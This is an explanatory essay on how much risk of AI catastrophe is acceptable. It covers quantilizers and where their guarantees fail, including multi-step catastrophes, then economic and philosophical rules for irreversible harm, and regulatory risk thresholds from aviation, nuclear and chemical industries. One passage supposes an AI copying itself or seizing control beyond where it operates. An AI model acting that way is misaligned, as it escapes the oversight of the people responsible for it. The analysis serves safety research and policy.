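$$\max_S \; \min_{I \,:\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim D}[I(a)] \geq -k} \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim S}[U(a) + I(a)]$$

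If hidden effects can only be harmful, a quantilizer loses at most k/q to them on average, and no other strategy with the same limit on this loss guarantees a higher score. The guarantee fails if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as bad. For example, people might take two actions equally often, one with a hidden effect of +100 and the other with −100. These effects average to zero, but the quantilizer might always pick the harmful action. The bound on the probability of a catastrophe still holds in that case, because the good effects of some actions don't make catastrophes from other actions less probable.

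That bound is useless when D(C) is at least q, because D(C)/q is then at least 1, and no probability exceeds 1. The AI that chose the best of a million plans was in effect a quantilizer with q of about one in a million, and the guardrail's mistakes made up one plan in 100,000. The bound on the AI's probability of choosing a mistake was therefore about 10, which doesn't rule out the near-certain failure.

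Risk adds up over a quantilizer's decisions, as it does over the runs of a plant, but the bound weakens much faster if a catastrophe takes several steps. Suppose it takes three steps, and a person who has taken the earlier ones has a 1 per cent chance of taking the next. People would then complete all three once in a million attempts. A quantilizer that applies q = 0.01 separately to each step can raise each probability by a factor of 100, so it may complete all three every time. Ranking whole plans instead of single steps keeps the factor at 100, but a computer then has to handle an enormous number of plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to repeated decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm, on the assumption that the hidden costs of separate decisions are independent, which doesn't hold for a catastrophe that takes three coordinated steps.

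To use the bound, a developer also has to know how often people cause catastrophes. Carey tested quantilizers on three computer games, using only 380 human games for one of them, a version of pinball. If all 380 had been harmless, the rule of three would limit D(C) to about 0.8 per cent, and with q = 0.01 the bound on Q(C) would be 79 per cent. To lower that bound to one in a million, D(C) would have to be below 10⁻⁸, which would take 300 million harmless demonstrations. People may cause catastrophes more often than that, and a developer with fewer demonstrations would need some other reason to believe they don't.

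In all three games, a program that simply maximised the stated score did so at the expense of the real goal, and the quantilizers did better at that goal. With q = 0.01, the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation in one game, in which a simulated robot hops on one leg, but did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theory had offered a guarantee only for pinball, one of the two games where they did worse, so the guarantee was a poor guide to where quantilizers would beat imitation.

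*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limits on optimisation are not worth the lost performance, because they make an AI worse at planning in every task, including harmless ones. It describes training that ignores the distant consequences of an action as more promising, since this need not reduce performance over short periods. The lost performance is a strong objection to quantilizers in ordinary products, where a competitor can leave the limit out. It is a weaker objection for a small number of decisions with irreversible consequences, for which a developer might accept worse plans. But the developer can't recover the lost performance without giving up some protection, because halving q doubles the bound on the probability of a catastrophe.

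## Whether irreversible harm calls for a stricter rule than expected loss

A developer who accepts worse plans to make a catastrophe less likely still has to decide when it is unlikely enough. Suppose that the bound on its probability is true, leaving aside the chance of a flaw in the argument behind it. Economists would normally compare expected values. If an action brings a benefit B and has a probability p of causing a loss L, the expected loss is pL, so the action is worth taking if

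$$p < \frac{B}{L}$$

Suppose an AI system would bring the world $1 trillion in benefits but might kill all 8 billion people. At $10 million per life, a typical American estimate, the loss L is $8 × 10¹⁶, so the expected loss exceeds the benefits if the probability of that outcome is above one in 80,000. If the loss of future generations makes L a hundred times larger, this cut-off falls to one in 8 million.

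An expected-loss rule already treats irreversible harm more strictly, since a harm with no recovery counts as a larger loss. People who want a still stricter rule have to explain why counting a larger loss isn't enough. Some of their arguments would justify forbidding any risk of catastrophe, while others would justify only a lower cut-off or a delay.

### When the loss has no limit

The highest acceptable probability of failure, B/L, shrinks towards 0 as the loss L grows, and if L is infinite, no probability above 0 is acceptable. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved that finite losses can have a similar effect if they have no upper limit and nobody knows how quickly their probabilities shrink as the losses grow.

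This result, the *dismal theorem*, concerns how much people should give up today to have one more unit of consumption for certain in an uncertain future. The answer depends on *marginal utility*, the value of an extra unit, which is higher for people who have less. In the standard formula, marginal utility is $C^{-\gamma}$, where C is consumption and γ measures aversion to risk. With γ = 2, halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them. A disaster that reduces consumption from 1 to $e^{-y}$ raises marginal utility to $e^{\gamma y}$. If f(y) is the probability density of a disaster of size y, expected marginal utility is

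$$\int e^{\gamma y} f(y)\,dy$$

If f is a normal distribution with a known spread, it shrinks fast enough to keep this integral finite. But scientists have to estimate the spread from limited data, with few or no extreme events. Once they allow for errors in the estimate, the distribution has a *fat tail*, in which f shrinks only like a power of y, such as 1/y¹⁰. The exponential eventually outgrows any power of y, so the integral is infinite. More data raise the power, but the integral remains infinite for any finite amount of data.

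Taken literally, this means people should sacrifice almost everything to reduce the danger slightly, which Weitzman doesn't recommend. The formal version of the theorem includes a minimum level of consumption, below which people die, and shows that the integral grows without limit as society places a higher value on its survival. Weitzman concludes that such dangers call for more caution but admits not knowing how much more. The paper is about climate change, but its list of other possible catastrophes includes "runaway computer systems".

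The theorem also reveals a gap in any bound on the probability of harm above a fixed size. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compares two distributions for future global warming. Both give about a 10 per cent chance of more than 4.5 °C. But the chance of more than 20 °C is 0.0045 per cent with the thin-tailed distribution and 1.7 per cent with the fat-tailed one, about 380 times as high. A bound on the probability of exceeding 4.5 °C would hold equally for both distributions.

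Pindyck's reply to the theorem is that marginal utility can't really be infinite. Zero consumption usually means death, and people put a very high but finite value on avoiding death. In Pindyck's example, warming of T degrees divides consumption by 1 + T, and γ is 2. Marginal utility is 1 if there is no warming. If it stops rising once consumption has fallen to a certain level, its expected value is as follows.

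| Consumption at which marginal utility stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 9 per cent of normal | 12.7 | 12.8 |
| 1 per cent | 13.0 | 62.6 |
| 0.1 per cent | 13.0 | 298 |
| No limit | 13.0 | Infinite |

With the highest of these limits, the fat tail hardly matters. But Weitzman anticipated this reply. He pointed out that any such limit replaces infinity with a number that depends heavily on where someone sets it, as the table shows. Pindyck's argument removes the demand for unlimited sacrifice, but the limit still depends on a judgment about how bad the worst outcome would be.

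Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, adds that the theorem includes no choice between policies. If no policy would prevent the worst outcomes, they shouldn't affect the decision, however large their expected loss. For an AI developer, the relevant figure is therefore how much deployment would change the probability of a catastrophe.

### Maximin and precaution limited to catastrophe

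The *maximin* rule is a more direct rejection of expected value. It ignores probabilities and selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls defended it for situations that meet three conditions: nobody has reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

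Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, describes how the philosopher Stephen Gardiner based a precautionary principle on these conditions. Gardiner imagines two options. With the first, you either receive $100 or are shot. With the second, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, it seems foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50. By the same reasoning, if a catastrophe is a realistic possibility and avoiding it means giving up little, people should avoid it without waiting for an estimate of its probability.

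A true bound removes the first condition. If people know that the probability of catastrophe lies between 0 and ε, they are in what Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty. Even at probability ε, the action is worth taking if the expected loss, εL, is less than the benefit, B. Someone who assumes the most pessimistic probability would therefore use the same test as someone who follows the expected-loss rule.

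The second condition often fails too. Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Maximin can require large sacrifices even when the danger is remote. Suppose one option offers a 99.9999 per cent chance of great wealth and a 0.0001 per cent chance of something terrible, while the other offers a 60 per cent chance of a very bad outcome and a 40 per cent chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin requires choosing the second. A society that followed the rule could also spend everything on preventing one possible catastrophe, leaving nothing for other dangers, including some with a 90 per cent chance of happening.

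In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls choosing the option with the best worst case a terrible idea for regulation in general, but defends this rule for some cases. The rule is most appealing when one option's worst case is far worse than another's and the safer option gives up little. This is true for a company that could do its work with a weaker, safer model at slightly higher cost, but not for a country that would have to give up cures for major diseases.

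Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, object that arguments like Gardiner's usually assume a cheap, safe alternative without showing that one exists. Nobody knows in enough detail how to build a world energy system without carbon emissions, and the measures that might achieve it carry serious risks of their own. A ban on advanced AI raises the same question, because the losses it would cause depend on what people would use instead.

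Any rule that demands zero risk also has a consistency problem. Sunstein argues in *The Paralyzing Principle* that a universal demand for precaution forbids every step, "including no step at all", because every option carries risk. Suppose civilization has a 2 in 10,000 chance of ending in a pandemic this century, and an AI could prevent the pandemic but would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending civilization. A zero-risk rule would forbid both using the AI and doing without it.

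The philosopher Daniel Steel answers that people may use a precautionary principle to justify a measure only if the same principle doesn't also forbid it. A ban on the AI would fail this test if the pandemic also counts as a catastrophe that people must avoid. This removes the contradiction but also the demand for zero risk, since people then have to compare the dangers of acting with those of not acting. In the example, they would use the AI because the total risk is lower with it.

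### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, also want to limit precaution to catastrophes, but for a different reason. A gambler who loses everything can't keep playing. Anyone who keeps taking the same small risk of ruin will almost certainly be ruined eventually, even if each bet looks reasonable. Because the ruin of humanity or the biosphere would last forever, they treat the harm as infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. They conclude that people should avoid such risks whatever the benefits, and that anyone who proposes an action with a suspected risk of ruin has to show that it is safe.

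Small risks add up over many projects, even if each project passes the expected-loss test. But ruin is inevitable only if the risks don't shrink fast enough. If the first project has a risk of one in 1,000 and each later project has half the risk of the one before, the total risk is less than one in 500, however many projects there are. Repetition is therefore a reason to limit the total risk, but it doesn't show that every individual risk has to be zero.

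If ruin had infinite cost, only a zero probability of it would be acceptable. But every option, including doing nothing, has some probability of ruin, so every option would have an infinite expected loss, and a one in a billion chance would be as bad as an even chance. People could still choose the option with the lowest probability of ruin and consider benefits only to break ties, but they would then have to accept a century of poverty to reduce that probability from one in a billion to 0.999 in a billion.

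Taleb and colleagues avoid some of these consequences by treating ordinary natural risks as practically zero, because the Earth has survived them for billions of years. They also restrict the principle to harms that can spread across the world, and require "scientific near-certainty" of safety rather than certainty. A low enough bound might meet that standard. In practice, then, their principle sets a very low limit on the probability of harm, although their argument about infinite loss would justify only a limit of zero.

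Restricting the principle to harms that spread makes it usable, but applying it then depends on a scientific judgment about which harms can spread. Taleb and colleagues want severe limits on genetically modified crops but not on nuclear power, whose possible harm they consider more limited. Weitzman thinks modified crops are much less likely than climate change to cause a disaster, because countless mutations have already occurred in nature and those useful to farmers rarely help a plant survive in the wild. For AI, the dispute would be over whether a system could copy itself or seize control beyond where it operates.

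### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that if people can't undo a decision and may learn more later, keeping the choice open has a value of its own. Suppose an AI system would bring benefits of $10 billion a year for ten years. There is a 1 per cent chance that it has a hidden fault, which would cause an irreversible loss of $5 trillion before the system brought any benefit. The expected value of using it now, in billions of dollars, is

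$$0.99 \times 100 - 0.01 \times 5{,}000 = 49$$

Using the system now is better than never using it. But suppose a year of research would reveal any fault, and the system would then be used only if it had none. Waiting would lose a year's benefits, but its expected value would still be 0.99 × $90 billion = $89.1 billion. Even if the research had only a 50 per cent chance of finding a fault, waiting would be worth $64.1 billion.

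This argument still uses expected value, but it includes the option of delay, which people leave out when they compare only "now" with "never". It requires a delay only for as long as people are likely to learn enough from waiting. In the example, a year's wait would not be worthwhile if the research had less than about a 20 per cent chance of finding the fault. For irreversible harm, the knowledge also has to come from theory or from tests that can't themselves cause the catastrophe.

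Precautions can be irreversible too. Pindyck notes that emissions stay in the air for a very long time, which is a reason to act early, but that money spent on climate policy can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait. Delaying a medical AI also does irreversible harm, since people who die in the meantime can't benefit from it later.

### Extra weight for the worst outcomes

Some people would refuse a gamble with a favourable expected value because they care more about its worst outcome than its probability suggests. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of *risk-weighted expected utility* allows for this. For an action that brings B unless it causes a catastrophe with loss L, the value is

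$$-L + r(1-p)\,(B+L)$$

The calculation starts from the value of the worst outcome and adds the improvement from avoiding it, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of that improvement. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², which gives a 90 per cent chance a weight of 0.81.

When L is much larger than B, squaring roughly halves the cut-off. In the example of the $1 trillion AI, the cut-off falls from one in 80,000 to one in 160,000, and x¹⁰ would reduce it to about one in 800,000. This kind of risk aversion therefore lowers the cut-off without requiring zero risk. The cut-off would be zero only if r dropped abruptly just below certainty, for example from 1 to 0.9. But then people would pay a large sum to reduce a probability from 10⁻³⁰ to 0, and almost nothing to reduce it from 2 per cent to 1 per cent.

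### Pascal's mugging

Even the ordinary expected-loss rule can be too strict if someone is free to make L as large as they like. In a thought experiment called *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger asks for your wallet and threatens to use magic to kill 10²⁰ people if you refuse. If you think there is one chance in 10¹⁵ that the threat is real, the expected number of deaths is 100,000. If you find the threat less credible, the stranger can name a larger number. Philosophers call a rule *fanatical* if it lets tiny probabilities of enormous stakes override everything else.

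Nordhaus finds the same problem in the formula behind the dismal theorem. If marginal utility is unlimited, the formula implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the probability of a collision is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Capping L solves this because B/L then stops falling, but further deaths hardly count once L is near the cap.

Supporters of precaution usually answer that it should apply only to dangers that aren't fanciful. Hopster lists several names for this condition, including the "anti-paranoia requirement" and the "de minimis requirement". In practice, the condition requires a minimum probability, and Weitzman considers such minimums arbitrary. The minimum also has to apply to the total risk from everything an AI does, not to each action separately.

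In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) applies expected-loss reasoning to the public debate about AI. The title refers to the principle that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price criticises an editorial in the journal *Nature* that dismissed extinction from AI as a distraction from present harms. He argues that because wrongly dismissing the danger could kill everyone, people who want to set it aside need far stronger evidence than those who want to take it seriously.

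Price takes a rough upper limit on acceptable risk from commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. A decision with that probability of killing everyone would cause 800 expected deaths. But the aviation figure is per flight, and Price doesn't say what the equivalent of a flight would be for AI. If developers made such decisions as often as airlines fly, about 100,000 times a day, the catastrophe would probably happen within a year.

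Price accepts that the mugging objection is reasonable in principle, but replies that in practice we have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm. Price adds that the objection hardly matters for AI because the probabilities experts give are "very far from tiny". This is a good reply to people who want to ignore the danger now. It doesn't help a developer who already has a true bound of 10⁻¹², because the remaining probability is tiny. To decide whether that probability still matters, the developer needs a limit on L or a minimum probability.

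### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses expected value to ask how much risk of extinction people should accept for the benefits of AI. In the simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent for each year of use, but each year also brings a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies. Jones made up the risk figure for illustration. Survivors keep their higher consumption forever, and people should go on using the AI until

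$$v(c) = \frac{\text{growth rate}}{\text{annual risk of extinction}}$$

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life to someone with consumption c, measured in years of their consumption. An average American consumes about $40,000 a year and values a year of life at about $250,000, so v is about 6. As people get richer, v rises. With the figures above, they should stop when v reaches 10.

How long people should use the AI depends on γ. With γ = 1, they should use it for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have taken a 4 per cent risk. The answers differ because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1, so extra consumption soon adds little, while extinction would destroy everything people already have. If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the ratio is 5, already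 below 6, so an average American should refuse to use the AI at all.

In Jones's second model, people take a one-time risk of extinction when they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking for each of four possible benefits.

| γ | 10 per cent growth | 10 per cent growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
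|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

For γ = 2, even infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9 to 7.1 per cent, but halving the death rate raises it to 29 per cent. Longer lives have a larger effect because they add years of life, which is also what extinction takes away. If AI doubled everyone's lifespan, a 50 per cent chance of extinction would leave the expected number of years lived unchanged.

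Giving more weight to future welfare can make this result more extreme. When Jones does so, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption alone falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. If the death rate also halves, the acceptable risk rises to 91 per cent, because future generations would also live longer.

All these figures are far above the one in 80,000 calculated earlier with the same rule, because Jones assumes benefits worth several per cent or more of everything at stake, whereas a benefit of $1 trillion is about a hundred-thousandth of the loss if everyone died. A developer therefore can't use Jones's figures to justify a 4 per cent risk for a product that only saves office workers some time.

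Jones also acknowledges that the model treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction like the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, though many people think extinction is worse, and that it leaves out the option of waiting until safety research has reduced the risk. Houlden's *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* adds a pause to the model. After correcting a programming error in August 2025, Houlden found that some pause is best under certain assumptions.

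If AI would halve the death rate, each year of delay would lead to roughly 40 million more deaths. A one-year pause would then save lives on balance among people alive today only if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than half a percentage point. If the risk is 29 per cent, research that removed a tenth of it would easily justify the pause, even though AI is acceptable under the model at that level of risk. But if the risk is one in a million, eliminating it would save only 8,000 expected lives. The pause would be worthwhile only for someone who counted the loss of future generations as about 5,000 times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive.

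The same values can justify large spending on safety. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) lists a newer paper on how much to spend to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. At $10 million per life, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, or two and a half years of average American consumption. This excludes any value for future generations.

### Risks that people impose on others

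Nobody can opt out of a risk of extinction the way they can choose not to fly. This matters because people would reasonably accept different levels of risk, and society can't give each of them the level they prefer. In Jones's first model, with γ = 2 and a 2 per cent annual risk, an average American refuses to use the AI. Someone with half the average American's consumption values a year of life less in proportion to income, and would use the AI for about five years, accepting a 10 per cent risk of extinction.

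The people who decide may also bear little of the loss. Suppose a company would receive $100 billion of the $1 trillion benefit and could lose at most its own value of $1 trillion. If it counted only its own expected gain and loss, it would accept a probability of catastrophe of up to 10 per cent, 8,000 times the cut-off for society as a whole.

Some courts have refused to weigh risks imposed on people's lives against benefits. Johnson cites a 1946 case in which an American appeals court ruled against coal mining that could have made railway tracks subside, declaring that it "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". If applied to every risk to life, this principle would also forbid running trains. Steigleder and colleagues observe that rights-based ethical theories have the same problem, because they tend to forbid people from imposing any risk on each other.

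A common reply is that people may impose risks on each other when everyone benefits from the arrangement. Drivers endanger other drivers, but each gains the freedom to drive. A developer's risk of causing extinction fits this pattern only if the benefits reach those who bear the risk. If the catastrophe happens, no one can compensate them. Buchak instead suggests assuming that people whose attitudes to risk we don't know are as cautious as anyone could reasonably be. This would lower the cut-off for imposed risks, but not to zero.

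Requiring everyone's consent would be stricter than limiting expected loss, since one person could veto an AI. If others need that AI to survive, however, the veto would impose a risk on them without their consent. A vote would avoid this deadlock, but the losing side would still have to live with a risk or delay it rejected.

Future generations can't vote. Steigleder and colleagues discuss the philosopher Henry Shue's argument that people today exploit their descendants if they leave them a risk of catastrophe to avoid a bearable sacrifice. The argument is persuasive when the sacrifice is bearable and the benefits of taking the risk go mainly to people alive now. It is weaker for an AI that would cure diseases for centuries, because excessive caution would then harm future people too.

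## How an acceptable probability is chosen

A *risk threshold* is the highest probability of a harm of given severity that a decision-maker will accept. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and chemical works have long had to set numerical thresholds amid disputes about the risks these industries impose on people. These thresholds are often quoted in discussions of AI, but each covers a particular harm and exposure, and regulators chose each for reasons that may not apply elsewhere.

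### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour for "failure conditions which would prevent continued safe flight and landing". The limit applies to each kind of failure, such as the loss of all flight controls, and not to the aircraft as a whole. European guidance on the equivalent rule explains the number. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these, or 10⁻⁷ per flight-hour. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They made the admittedly arbitrary assumption that an aircraft has about 100 kinds of failure that could destroy it, and allowed each kind a hundredth of the total, or 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour.

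The limit therefore began as a crash rate that the public already put up with. A fleet that flies 50 million hours a year could meet the limit and still lose five aircraft a year to system faults.

In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's risk of death is "unacceptable" above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 10⁻⁶. These are thresholds for *individual risk*, the chance that one particular person dies. British regulators defended them by comparison with everyday dangers. The upper threshold, one in 10,000, was roughly the yearly risk of dying on the roads when they chose it, and the lower one, one in a million, is small compared with the risks people take with gas and electricity at home.

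Individual risk is a poor measure of catastrophe because it doesn't depend on how many people would die together. Suppose an AI had a one in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone. Each person's risk would be at the upper British limit, the same as that of a lone farmer living beside a reactor at that limit. But the expected number of deaths would be 800,000 a year, compared with one every 10,000 years if only the farmer were at risk. At the "broadly acceptable" level, the expected toll from the AI would still be 8,000 a year.

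Regulators therefore also limit *societal risk*, often with a curve that relates the frequency of accidents to the number of deaths. Such a limit usually has the form

$$F(N) \leq \frac{C}{N^a}$$

where F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people, C sets the overall strictness, and a determines how much rarer larger accidents have to be. With a = 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, much as the expected-loss rule would require. Dutch guidelines for chemical sites use a = 2, so it must be a hundred times rarer. British guidance gives a single point: at one industrial site, an accident with 50 or more deaths is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 years. Analysts often extend this point to other numbers of deaths with a = 1.

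| Deaths | British limit, extended with a = 1 | Dutch limit, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁴ per year | 10⁻⁷ per year |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ per year | 10⁻⁹ per year |
| 8 billion | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² per year | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ per year |

Neither country's regulators intended the extrapolation in the last row. The two limits differ by a factor of 1,000 at 100 deaths and by a factor of 80 billion at 8 billion deaths. The limit for extinction would thus depend almost entirely on an exponent that officials picked for chemical works. AI regulators can borrow the practice of stating the harm, the exposure and the frequency, but they would need their own reasons for the numbers they choose.

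### Reducing risk below the limit

Operators often have to do more than meet a limit. When a risk falls between the two British nuclear limits, the operator has to make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means taking every further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, a test that goes back to a 1949 English case about a coal miner's death.

The duty would be very demanding for a risk of extinction. A precaution that cut the yearly probability from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶ would save 8,000 expected lives a year. At $10 million per life, that is worth $80 billion a year, and a developer might have to spend several times as much before the cost became grossly disproportionate. If the developer then treated 10⁻⁶ as broadly acceptable, the duty would end there, although halving the probability again would save another 4,000 expected lives a year.

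Koessler and colleagues also mention the use of the best available technology as a criterion. This works well in an industry whose best technology is safe, but in AI it would permit a dangerous system whenever nobody knew how to build a safer one.

### Numbers proposed for AI

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has compared AI with nuclear power in talks and interviews. People expect the chance of a meltdown to be about one in a million per year or less. Extinction would be far worse, so Russell has suggested that its probability should be far lower, about one in 100 million per year.

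The comparison with nuclear power supports a limit below 10⁻⁶ per year, but it doesn't determine how far below. Russell's limit of 10⁻⁸ is a hundred times stricter than the nuclear one, but extinction would kill millions of times as many people as a meltdown that killed 1,000. A limit set in proportion to deaths would be about 10⁻¹³ per year. On the other hand, a 10⁻⁸ annual risk of extinction means 80 expected deaths a year, fewer than many accepted technologies cause. Russell's figure is best understood as a judgment about what is reasonable to demand.

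Before the first atomic bomb test, Manhattan Project physicists calculated whether the explosion could set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. Max Tegmark wants AI companies to make a similar calculation before they build superintelligence. He calls the probability of losing control the "Compton constant", after the physicist Arthur Compton. In a 1959 magazine article, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Press coverage of Tegmark's proposal gave the figure as one in three million, which is a ninth of Buck's figure.

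Even the original version is a doubtful precedent. The physicist Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem, later denied that there had ever been such a probability. The physicists had found that, even under pessimistic assumptions, a reaction in the air would lose more energy than it produced. Their argument was therefore closer to a worst-case guarantee with a safety margin than to a risk threshold. Nobody has an equally well-tested theory for calculating whether people would lose control of an AI. Tegmark's demand that companies publish a calculation is reasonable, but Compton's number is little help in deciding what result would be good enough.

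Experts' estimates of the risk are separate from the level of risk anyone should accept. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports one estimate from September 2026. Even if a 10 per cent risk were spread evenly over a century, it would be about 0.1 per cent a year, or 100,000 times Russell's suggested limit. The gap is so large that anyone who accepts both numbers can't defend the current course by disputing the exact limit.

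Public surveys also mostly measure how large people think the risk is. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. *民調：大多數美國人認為人工智能毀滅人類的風險真實存在* (俄羅斯衛星通訊社, 2026), from the Chinese service of the Russian state agency Sputnik, gives more detailed results. Some 43 per cent would accept the United States falling behind other countries if that made AI safer, while 37 per cent would take risks to keep the lead. Respondents also preferred pausing work on more advanced systems to continuing it, by 48 to 31 per cent.

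These answers show whether people would choose safety over an advantage, but not the probability at which they would change their minds. Someone who favours a pause at a perceived risk of 10 per cent might oppose one at 0.1 per cent. Researchers could ask about this directly, as they have for self-driving cars, although few people have a settled opinion about the difference between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸.

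### Dividing a limit among systems

A limit for society has to become a limit for each developer before anyone can apply it. Suppose a government decides that the probability of an AI catastrophe may be at most 10⁻⁶ per year, and that 100 systems are capable of causing one. An equal division gives each system 10⁻⁸ per year. If each takes a billion actions a year, the limit per action is

$$\frac{10^{-6}}{100 \times 10^9} = 10^{-17}$$

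The division doesn't require the systems to fail independently, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. But each share covers only the catastrophes that one system could cause by itself, so any catastrophe that two systems could cause together needs its own share.

A probability of 10⁻¹⁷ is far too small to demonstrate by testing, and a single action may be the wrong unit for the limit. Koessler and colleagues point out that much of the risk could come from a few decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. A developer who makes ten such decisions a year about one system could allow a probability of 10⁻⁹ for each, as long as this includes everything the system might do as a result. The yearly limit would stay the same, but the limit per decision would be 100 million times the limit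 per action.

Somebody also has to divide the total acceptable risk among AI systems. Aviation regulators could divide theirs by 100 because one manufacturer is responsible for a whole aircraft and an authority has to certify it. No authority has this power over all the world's AI developers. If ten countries each allowed the systems within their borders a total risk of 10⁻⁶ per year, people everywhere could face a risk of 10⁻⁵ per year. If the number of systems then grew from 100 to 1,000, each system's share would have to shrink to a tenth, the total risk would have to rise, or newcomers would have to be kept out. Established developers would have a reason to prefer keeping newcomers out.

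Equal shares can also be wasteful. Suppose 99 of the systems can easily reach 10⁻⁹ per year, while one that discovers medicines can't get below 5 × 10⁻⁷. Their combined risk is about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per year, which is within the limit for society, but equal shares would forbid the medical system. A regulator could give it a larger share because of its benefits, or let developers trade shares, as power companies trade pollution permits. However, inspectors can measure a power plant's emissions, whereas a developer's unused share of risk can only be estimated, and the developer could profit from making the estimate too low.

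### Using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommend risk thresholds but advise companies not to depend on them directly, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. They say companies should rely mainly on *capability thresholds*, levels of AI ability that trigger safeguards, and use a risk threshold to help set those levels. They would use a third type, the *compute threshold*, only to pick out models that need closer examination, because the amount of computation used in training is easy to measure but a poor indicator of risk.

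The method starts with a limit on the probability of some harm. Analysts then identify the ways a model could contribute to that harm. They estimate how capable a model would have to be for the risk to exceed the limit, and which safeguards would bring the risk back under it.

Suppose 100 people a year try to make a biological weapon with a model's help, and a regulator allows the model to add at most 0.1 per cent to the yearly probability that someone succeeds.

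| Model's ability | Added chance of success per attempt | Added risk per year without safeguards | Share of attempts that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01% | None |
| Level 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 1% | 90% |
| Level 3 | 10⁻² | 63% | 99.9% |

The capability threshold is level 2, and the developer must install safeguards that stop 90 per cent of attempts before releasing a model that reaches it. Evaluators then only have to test whether a model has reached level 2, which is much easier than estimating the probability of an attack.

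The simplification no longer holds if the number of people who try rises. If it reaches 1,000, the same level 2 model with the same safeguards adds about 1 per cent to the yearly risk, ten times the limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of capability thresholds in general, because they often leave out the circumstances in which people use a model. A developer therefore has to repeat the calculation when those circumstances change.

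Risk thresholds have advantages even when estimates are poor. If a company sets its limit in advance, it can't find a risk of 10⁻⁴ and then declare that level acceptable. Koessler and colleagues add that a limit helps a company spend its safety budget consistently and keeps it from committing too early to particular safeguards. But a threshold also rewards whoever produces the lowest estimate. And a general-purpose technology has so many uses that its harms and benefits are hard to list, let alone compare.

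Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. This is sensible while estimates may be wrong by several orders of magnitude, but it weakens the main advantage of a threshold, which is to prevent a company from reasoning its way to the decision it wanted. A company can still do that if it may override its threshold when other considerations seem more important. Koessler and colleagues don't propose a number, and consider regulators the most legitimate people to set one.

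### What experts agree on

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports what specialists said about this when surveyed by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Of the 379 people invited in autumn 2024, 166 took part and 116 finished. Participants came from universities, governments, companies and civil society, and rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

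| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may understate risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about deployment | 1.22 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
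| Risk thresholds should help to set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
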